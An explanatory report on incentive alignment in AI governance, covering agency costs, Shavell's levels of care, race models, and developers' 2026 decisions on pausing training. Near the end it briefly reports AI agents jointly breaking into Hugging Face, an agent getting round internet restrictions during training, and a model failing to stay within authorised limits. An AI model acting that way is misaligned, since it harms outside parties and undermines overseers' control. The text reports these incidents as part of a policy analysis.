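# Incentive alignment in AI governance: developers, regulators and the public

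## What does it mean to align an institution's incentives?

Incentive alignment means arranging rewards and penalties so that the action that best serves a person or organisation also serves the people it affects. Economists and lawyers developed the idea for company directors, employees and drivers. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that steer artificial intelligence. In this field, the idea applies mainly to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), the regulators who oversee them, and the public, which stands to gain from the technology and would bear much of the loss if it went badly wrong.

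The worry behind incentive alignment dates back to at least 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as closely as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with Smith's remark and gave economists much of the vocabulary they still use. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) traces the legal side of the subject to eighteenth-century writings on crime by Beccaria and Bentham, and to a revival among economists and lawyers in the 1960s and 1970s.

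Incentive alignment differs from AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A developer with strong reasons to be careful can still build a system that pursues unintended goals. It can also build a system that does exactly what the company's managers want but harms other people as a result.

### The basic concepts

A homeowner who hires a builder to insulate her loft will meet most of the ideas that the subject needs.

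An incentive is a reward or penalty that changes which action suits a person best. If a homeowner pays her builder by the day, he has a reason to work slowly, whereas if she pays a fixed sum for the job, he has a reason to hurry. He may resist the temptation in either case.

When a homeowner hires a builder, she is the principal and he is her agent. Jensen and Meckling define this relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions. Problems arise because the two want somewhat different things and the agent usually knows more. Only the builder knows how thick the insulation is behind the plasterboard. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and it is hard to remove because people often hire agents for knowledge they lack themselves.

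This creates three kinds of cost, which Jensen and Meckling together call agency costs. The homeowner may pay a surveyor to inspect the work (monitoring). The builder may pay for a guarantee that compensates her if the work fails (bonding). The insulation may still be a little thinner than she would have chosen (residual loss). Jensen and Meckling held that eliminating this divergence generally costs something, so perfect incentive alignment is a poor benchmark. The practical test is whether another hour of the surveyor's time saves the homeowner more than it costs her.

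Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A builder whose insurer pays for faulty work has less reason to check the joists.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. When a homeowner hires a builder, the neighbours put up with dust and noise, though a mended roof may also keep water out of the house next door. Even if the homeowner and builder had full information and settled every disagreement, the noise would still disturb the neighbours. Much of the difficulty with AI is of this kind, because the people an accident would hurt are often neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers.

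A rule is incentive compatible when each participant does best for himself by acting as the rule's designer intended. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, illustrate this with two people who share a cake. If the person who cuts also chooses first, he takes nearly all of it. If he must choose second, self-interest leads him to cut it in half. Their other example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a vase is worth $100 to a bidder. A bid of $120 could win her the vase at $110, more than it is worth to her, and a bid of $80 could lose it to someone who offers $90. She can do no better than to bid the $100 that the vase is worth to her.

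Neither rule requires anyone to be generous, but the cake rule works only if the chooser can see what is in both slices. If the cutter could secretly put all the filling in one slice, he would again have a reason to cut unevenly.

### How incentive alignment differs from AI alignment

The two kinds of alignment can succeed or fail separately, which gives four combinations. The table adapts two cases from the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit, and the other two are invented.

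| | The AI system does what its operator intends | The AI system does not do what its operator intends |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's incentives are aligned with the interests of those affected | A taxi company pays for every crash that its driverless cars cause. It asks for cautious driving, and the cars drive cautiously. | Ted's firm would pay heavily for biased hiring, and Ted wants none. He removes race from the training data of a system that screens CVs. The system infers race from names and addresses and ranks applicants with bias. |
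| The operator's incentives are not aligned with those interests | Mark earns more when people spend longer on his social network. His recommendation system keeps them there and increases political polarisation. Mark changes nothing. | A shop's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they cannot have refunds. The shop wanted accurate answers, but it keeps the money and has little reason to look into the fault. |

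Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. They complain, with some justification, that definitions of AI alignment often refer to "our" goals without specifying whose. In this report, AI alignment means direct alignment. Social alignment also requires that the operator's goals take proper account of other people, and incentives are one way to bring that about.

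The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Better engineering would not help Mark's users and might hurt them, since a system that followed his wishes more exactly would hold their attention longer. A larger fine would help Ted's applicants only to the extent that it led him to test the system's rankings before relying on them. This is the main way incentives affect AI alignment. They influence how much time and money people spend on getting a system to behave as intended, but they cannot guarantee that the effort will succeed.

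### The chain of delegation

Several agents stand between the public and an AI system, and each is also someone else's principal. Voters elect a legislature, which passes a statute and gives a regulator money and powers to carry it out. The regulator sets requirements for the developer, whose managers direct the employees who train and run the system. Each party tends to know more about its own work than the party above it does. Engineers know which tests they skipped, managers know which warnings they overruled, and a regulator's staff know which inspections they never made.

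The link between regulator and developer is unusual because the regulator does not hire the developer, so it does not fit Jensen and Meckling's definition, which requires a contract. The developer has contracts with its shareholders, lenders, customers and staff. The public's interest in safety is an externality to those contracts, and the regulator's task is to make the developer account for harm that they leave out.

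From legislators down to employees, the usual tools for aligning incentives are pay, penalties and reputation. Legislators fear losing their seats, managers fear fines and losing customers, and engineers care about promotion and their standing with colleagues. These tools depend on the agent wanting something that the principal can give or take away.

Money may not motivate an AI system. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines whether the law and economics of agency apply to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Engineers could perhaps design such a system to value its own funds and fear losing them. Kolt thinks this could make matters worse, because a system with its own interests would have the conflicts of interest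 that agency law exists to control.

Kolt also argues that pay and penalties address the wrong problem in AI systems. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has a problem of motivation, whereas an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence. Kolt rightly says only that this is "often" so, since an AI system that pursued aims at odds with its user's would also have a problem of motivation. Even then, a bonus would work only if the system wanted what the bonus could buy.

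The word "reward", as engineers use it in training, can mislead. A training reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the system, making behaviour that scored well more likely later. This is more like forming a character than paying a wage. Korinek and Balwit make the same distinction when they say that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives to steer the agent, while AI alignment is about giving an agent the right goals to begin with.

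Zhang and colleagues propose extending incentive design to AI systems themselves. They would treat the systems as self-interested players that maximise whatever their training gave them to maximise, then choose rules, like the rule for cutting the cake, under which that pursuit produces what people want. Their position paper gives preliminary sketches of how this might work. It assumes that each system has a stable objective and that its designers can describe it well enough to write rules around it. Meeting those assumptions for a system whose objective nobody can state with confidence is a large part of what AI alignment has still to achieve.

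For now, a penalty for what an AI system does falls on the developer and its staff, and affects the system only through their decisions about how to train, test and limit it. The chain of delegation may also extend below the AI system. Kolt points out that an AI agent can create other agents to help it, and asks whether these should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human user. The user is likely to know even less about them than about the original agent.

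### A worked example: three levels of care

Economists have a simple way to measure how far a private incentive departs from the public interest. Shavell considers accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer's spending on care lowers the probability of an accident, and society's aim is to minimise that spending plus the expected loss from accidents. This total is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $100,000 counts as $10,000.

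In Shavell's table, an accident costs 100 and has a 15% probability if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected cost of accidents gives totals of 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care. Moderate care is therefore best for society, although high care would prevent more accidents. An injurer who never has to pay for the harm will take no care, because care costs him money without benefiting him.

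The same method applies to a frontier developer about to release a model. In this invented example, an accident would cause a social loss of $10bn, which is the total cost to everyone, including the developer. The developer's private loss, from damages, lost customers and repairs, would be $1bn. The remaining $9bn is an externality.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
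|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $40m | $400m |
| Basic | $10m | 2% | $30m | $210m |
| High | $50m | 1% | $60m | $150m |

The developer chooses basic care, at an expected cost of $30m, while society would choose high care, at an expected cost of $150m. The developer's own interest has already led it to halve the risk, so it is not reckless. It stops there because moving from basic to high care would cost another $40m and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which would reduce its expected loss by only $10m (1% of $1bn).

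The developer's choice of care depends on the size of its private loss, *L*. Basic care costs the developer $10m + 0.02*L*, and high care costs $50m + 0.01*L*. High care is cheaper when 0.01*L* is more than $40m, so the developer would choose it if *L* exceeded $4bn. By the same calculation, the developer would take no care if *L* were below $500m.

A change in the private loss between those two figures does not affect the developer's choice. A court or legislature that raised it from $1bn to $3bn would triple the developer's exposure without making it take more care. The private loss need not reach the full $10bn, because any loss above $4bn has the same effect. Real precautions come in finer steps than these three, so in practice a moderate increase would probably achieve something, but an incentive can be noticeably stronger than before and still be too weak.

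The threshold applies to society as well. If the accident would cost society less than $4bn in total, basic care would be the right choice and high care would be wasteful. The example also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount, and can pay $4bn.

### Sharing an aim, or acting as if one did

Jensen and Meckling described the general problem as inducing an agent "to behave as if he were maximizing the 'principal's' welfare". The words "as if" matter because incentives can change how an agent behaves but need not change what it cares about. A developer that takes great care because an accident would cost it $5bn may still be indifferent to what happens to anyone else.

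The company could also make the same choice because its managers care about losses to other people. Korinek and Balwit observe that concern for others ranges from slight to complete, and that a perfectly altruistic operator who understood what society wanted would need no outside incentive. For a rough idea of how much concern would be enough, suppose the managers in the example count each dollar lost by other people as some fraction *w* of a dollar lost by the company. They then count an accident as a loss of $1bn + *w* × $9bn, which exceeds $4bn once *w* is greater than one third. The managers need not be perfectly altruistic, but they would have to give strangers' losses a good deal more weight than those losses get on most balance sheets.

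People who share an aim have one clear advantage over people paid to serve it, which is that they keep acting well when no one is watching and in situations their contract doesn't cover. Someone who works for the payment has reason to do what the payment is based on. If it is easier to meet that measure than to serve the purpose behind it, he has reason to meet the measure instead.

The drawback of relying on shared goals is that outsiders cannot easily tell who holds them. Managers can profess concern for the public without feeling it, or lose that concern under commercial pressure, and their successors may never have had it. Korinek and Balwit add that even a sincere altruist becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants and answer to no democratic process. Incentives can influence people whose motives nobody can inspect. Most organisations combine incentives with efforts to shape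 people's goals. Employers, for example, pay their staff and also try to inspire them. Korinek and Balwit count such efforts, along with the way parents bring up children, among the means by which people change one another's goals as well as their rewards.

### Aligned with whom?

Calling incentives "aligned" means little unless we specify whose interests they serve. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that managers fail to restrain corporations because they have "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern." Their stock options make them rich when the share price rises. For shareholders, this is incentive alignment working as intended, but for people the company harms, it removes the one group of insiders who might have held the company back. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that own them.

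His evidence is a set of failures, such as Purdue Pharma's marketing of the opioid OxyContin, but these cannot show how often managers do restrain their companies. He also pictures the corporation as a machine with a single goal, and Jensen and Meckling had argued against such a picture long before. They wrote that a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among many people whose aims conflict, and that it is a mistake to give it motives as though it were a person. If they are right, nobody can align a company's incentives directly. One can only change what particular people stand to gain or lose, and the company's behavior will be the combined result of their decisions. A fine that the company pays years later, when the executives who took the risk have left, may have little effect on what executives do today.

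Most agents have several principals. A developer's managers answer to founders, investors, large customers and governments. A regulator may answer to a legislature and a president who disagree, and may play one off against the other and end up answering to neither. Each principal may also leave monitoring to the others.

The public is not a single principal either. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so there is no collective ranking for an agent to follow. Condorcet noticed this in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty is general. Korinek and Balwit conclude that although society has no complete ranking of outcomes, people agree about many of the most important choices, and an agent can respect that agreement.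 Nearly everyone would accept $40m of extra spending to halve the chance of a $10bn accident. People would agree far less about how long a developer should hold back a useful medical system for a small reduction in risk. Somebody has to answer that question before an incentive scheme can be designed, so the scheme cannot settle it.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

An incentive also has to be tied to a standard of behavior. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that governing frontier AI requires all three. Standards define, in agreed detail, what counts as safe and secure enough. Incentives give developers a reason to meet those standards, and evidence lets competitors, governments and the public confirm that developers have done so.

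The developer in the worked example shows why the three depend on one another. Suppose a regulator fines it for taking less than high care. High care costs the developer $30m more than basic care once its own expected losses are counted, so a fine just above $30m would be enough if the regulator always detected the violation. If the regulator detected it only one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $300m. If the regulator never detected it, no fine would be large enough, and the developer could announce high care while paying for basic care. The regulator also needs a written definition of high care before it can enforce the requirement.

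The dependence is weaker for liability. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. In Shavell's model, this alone leads them to take the right level of care, without a written standard or prior inspection. Strict liability does require proof of who caused the harm, and an injurer able to pay for it. Brundage's claim therefore holds most firmly for rewards and penalties that depend on how a developer behaves before anything has gone wrong.

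Brundage prefers a United States federal law that fines developers for breaking a specific set of standards and encourages them to report mistakes honestly. But he also wants pressure from several independent sources, partly so that the capture of one does not undo the rest. Governments and companies could make safety a condition of purchase, investors could examine it before a large investment, and insurers could charge careful developers less. For evidence, he looks to disclosure by the companies, assessment by outsiders with varying degrees of access, and protection for employees who report wrongdoing. He describes the European Union's AI Act as having incentives, standards and evidence at different stages. The Act provides for fines, a code of practice was to supply the standards, and people were still arguing over how much outside assessment to require. He considers the scheme incomplete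 because, among other things, it leaves out the technical work of making systems safe and society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse.

Evidence sometimes has to come before the other two. *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in massive amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. According to the essay, this led the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. AI still largely lacks an equivalent. In January 2026, Brundage and co-authors wrote that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

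## Why might AI developers take more risk than the public would accept?

The developer in the worked example had no rivals. It took only basic care because other people would bear $9bn of a $10bn loss. Competition adds pressures that can make developers less careful, even when all of them would prefer to be more careful.

### Harm to outsiders

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several examples of externalities from AI. A biased program for assessing defendants before trial hurts the accused more than it hurts the court that bought it. If AI systems make people trust online sources less, the harm spreads so widely that nobody could easily make one company pay for it. Future generations may also be harmed, but they cannot sue a developer or stop buying from it.

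Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, added that a developer may misjudge the danger to itself because even specialists do not fully understand how complex AI models reach their decisions.

### The reward for being first

A company that launches first can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it gets an early claim on scarce chips, data and researchers. A month of safety testing costs the company wages and also gives a rival time to launch first. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the beliefs of AI executives add to the pressure to move quickly. Several have said that advanced AI will transform civilisation or might end it. People who think the winner will decide humanity's future have reason to race hard, whether or not they are right. Trout also suggests that the developer most willing to move fast is likely to be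 the one that most underestimates the risk.

The reward for being first may be smaller than it looks. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait to see what regulators require, and that some scholars think these advantages usually outweigh those of going first. Companies may also be competing to stay ahead rather than to reach a final prize, though close rivals would still have a reason to hurry.

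Like AI developers, drug companies gain from launching early, yet competition has not driven them to sell dangerous medicines. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. If so, a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes rivals to cut safety, happens only when outside penalties are weak and being first is valuable.

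### Research that rivals can copy, and a reputation they share

Suppose a new safety technique would cost $50m to develop and would save each of three developers $30m in expected accident losses. The industry would save $90m in total, but no developer will spend $50m alone to save itself $30m. If one did, its rivals could read the results and save $30m each without paying. Economists call such benefits spillovers. Trout expects spillovers to hold back exploratory research most, such as the search for entirely new ways to build safe systems, because the costs come early and ideas are easy to copy. A developer could keep its results secret to gain a commercial advantage, but its rivals' systems would then be less safe than if it had shared them.

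A shared reputation can also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, and its expansion slowed. Trout thinks a comparable AI accident would hurt every developer. Each one therefore bears only part of the damage its own carelessness could do to the industry's reputation, and it benefits from its rivals' care even if it takes little itself.

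A shared reputation can also lead companies to police one another. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes from a history of the period. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and presses weak operators to improve. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It had the support of a federal regulator that could take away a plant's licence if peer pressure failed. Askell and colleagues contrast it with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that had no such regulator behind it and is generally thought less successful. The nuclear operators also organised only after an accident, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that AI developers will do so before one.

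### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

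Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *se*, because the system works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to the rival's by *e*. But with *n* teams, this one would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut only makes its system more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, the teams take full precautions.

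With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Neither team gains from cutting safety, because both cut it equally and the more capable team wins, as it would have if both had been completely safe.

The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, with *μ* = 1.5 throughout.

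| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, more information can also raise it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind must cut safety to stay in front. Its safety level, or chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 1, runs a 70% risk of disaster.

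These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The only information in the model is about how capable the teams are. Armstrong and colleagues did not study what happens when teams can check how carefully their rivals behave. Each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Their result is a reason for caution about publishing who is ahead, but it does not count against inspecting rivals' precautions.

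### A game between two firms

A smaller example shows why such inspection can matter. Two firms each choose to be careful or go fast. The first number in each cell is what the firm gets, and the second is what its rival gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, the firm gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the firm gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast gets the firm 1 more either way, so both firms go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by going fast.

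A penalty above 1 for going fast makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, provided that firms expect to face it. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a firm that goes fast gets 2.5 against a careful rival, when care would get it 3, and −0.5 against a fast rival, when care would get it 0.

Now suppose that a firm going fast against a careful rival gets only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid its untested product. Care is now better if the rival is careful (3 against 2), but speed is still better if the rival goes fast (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. If the firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, its average payoff is 3*q* from care and 1 + *q* from speed, so care is better when *q* is more than one half. Good evidence that the rival will be careful may therefore be enough to make the firm careful without a penalty. A penalty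 of 0.5 for going fast would still help, by lowering the required probability from one half to one quarter.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the table. Firms cooperate more readily when they gain more from mutual care (the 3), lose less by being careful alone (the 0), gain less by exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and do worse when both go fast (the 1). The fifth factor is confidence in the other firm. Askell and colleagues also note that any change that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not always true.

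These payoff tables leave out harm to the public. Two firms might both do better by going fast than by being careful, while outsiders bear the harm. An agreement between the firms would then do nothing for the public, because neither would want to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with payoffs of this kind, called Deadlock. In each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole game, players who take risks may also lose what they have won. Players in a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 each, while those in a pair that never does can expect 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better for the players only when *p* is above about 13%. Below that, they do better by racing, however much harm it causes others.

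### Which game does AI development resemble?

Why developers might take more risk than the public would accept depends partly on the decision they face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle incentive conflicts, treats races to build more capable systems as Prisoner's Dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt.

Companies that interact repeatedly can punish a rival that stops cooperating, and Askell and colleagues observe that this can make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. Very rapid progress weakens this effect, because one company may gain such a large lead that its rivals have no later chance to retaliate.

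*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race at full speed or pace, letting its capability grow only as fast as safety knowledge.

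In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. The outcome depends on two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. The lower threshold is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. If the risk is below it, the firms race, because even a joint slowdown would cost them more than it saved. The upper threshold is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing alone. If the risk is above it, a leader would rather slow for a while than race forever, even against a rival that never slows. If the risk is between the two, either racing or pacing can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other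 to do.

Fear of disaster can restrain companies without a regulator, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A disaster that threatens outsiders far more than the companies could therefore fall below the lower threshold, where both firms race even though the public would want them to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted some of society's losses.

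Secrecy makes pacing harder in their model. If a company can develop a system internally for months before anyone sees it, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. For some levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but the teams they modeled could not respond to one another. Knowing about a rival's progress is more useful when it lets a company slow down on condition that the rival does too.

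*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm to others and the contest itself. An agreement between rivals could end the contest without making them any more patient. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. This agrees with most of Armstrong and colleagues' findings on adding teams.

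Fudenberg and Koh report that after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. This is some evidence that these executives think they would do better if everyone slowed down. But such support is easy to voice, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. On balance, the pace of development looks closest to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because extra speed is valuable and outsiders cannot easily see it. Shared safety practices look more like a Stag Hunt, especially where customers or recruits reward them.

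### Customers, recruits and the race to the top

Customers dislike systems that invent facts. Trout points out that a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so competition should lead developers to spend heavily on it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, therefore goes too far when it describes companies as having "every incentive to develop and deploy ever more powerful models with few guardrails".

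A customer can see that one chatbot makes fewer mistakes than another, but not that its developer has lowered the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. Trout therefore concludes that competition rewards everyday reliability and neglects catastrophic risk. He argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI products, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

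Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of training systems on human feedback, and 24% were about interpreting what happens inside a model. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend, which makes them easier to sell.

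Delaney and colleagues identified three neglected topics that they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study. They found one paper on deliberately building small examples of deceptive AI to test whether safety methods work on them, two on designing systems to be safe from the start (for instance, with mathematical proofs of how they will behave), and none on the danger from AI systems interacting with one another.

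The count leaves out unpublished safety research, which companies may keep private because it would also help competitors. It is also a poor guide to what the same companies study now. A year later, Trout still suspected that too little exploratory research was being done, though he inferred this mostly from its spillovers and early costs. He also cited a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

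Recruitment may do more than sales to reward precautions that customers cannot see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that mainly proposes legislation, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to match one another's safety practices. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Published safety research also contributes, because other companies can adopt it. Such copying gives each developer less reason to pay for research, but on this account it is also part of how one developer improves the others.

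Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, argues that Anthropic leads others to race when it races to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can set an example. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current practice is badly inadequate, and he notes that a company could set the example from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which could mislead rivals about what recruits want.

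Mowshowitz's objection is strong if speed itself is the danger. Better practices at every company would still help if the main risk came from carelessness at a given level of capability, but they help less if every company reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. Companies have matched each other's promises at least once recently, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, neither has fully kept that promise, partly because such access exposes trade secrets.

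### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. The news site Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely fits the race account. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes more care the larger its lead, and the new policy likewise makes caution depend on a lead. Anthropic lost no time or revenue through the change, but it gave up a promise that rivals could have relied on regardless of what they did themselves, which is valuable in a Stag Hunt.

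OpenAI's decisions don't fully fit either account. According to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The pause came after hundreds of its AI agents had jointly broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, a failure in the area where Delaney and colleagues had found no papers. In September an agent got round the internet restrictions on another training run, and the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause covering OpenAI's most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised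 to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

OpenAI lost weeks of training and a product launch through these decisions, more than we would expect in a simple race to the bottom. But the pauses came after incidents, when the company already faced a larger private loss from carrying on. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for business customers. Self-interest could explain everything OpenAI did, even if no rival had set an example.

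A delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is the hardest case for the race account to explain. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its work on AI alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

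Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. A company that cared only about finishing first would not choose such a delay, so the decision fits the race to the top better than anything else developers did that year. However, part of the benefit is private, since stolen weights would harm Anthropic as well as endanger the public. The length of the delay and the reasons for it are also known only from the company's own account. For the race to the top to work as Amodei describes, rivals would have to respond with delays of their own. If they do not, Anthropic will have been in the same position as the careful firm in the table that faces a fast one.

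## Did tying executives' pay to shareholders' returns make banks safer?

Managers decide how much care a company takes, and owners influence them largely through pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the chief executives of American banks held large stakes in their own banks. AI companies now pay their leaders in a similar way, and the banks' experience is relevant because a bank's failure also hurts many people who own no shares in it.

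Jensen and Meckling's argument begins with a manager who owns the whole company. If he spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office, he bears the whole cost. If he then sells 95% of the shares but stays on as manager, the same office costs him $5,000 and the new shareholders $95,000, so he will buy it if it is worth more than $5,000 to him. He also has less reason to do unpleasant work, such as closing a failing division, because he keeps only 5% of the benefit.

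The natural remedy is to give managers shares, so that they gain and lose along with the owners. Many companies also grant options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the share price ends up below the fixed price, the holder can avoid a loss by not buying, so options can make managers more willing to gamble. That may suit shareholders, since a manager with most of his savings in one company is often more cautious than investors who own shares in many.

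After the financial crisis, many people concluded that banks had done a bad job of tying executives' pay to shareholders' returns. The economist Alan Blinder called poor incentives one of the most fundamental causes of the crisis. The Obama administration wanted to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term performance and give shareholders a vote on it. Both proposals assumed that banks would have done better if their managers' interests had been more closely aligned with their shareholders'.

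### Banks whose chief executives had more at stake

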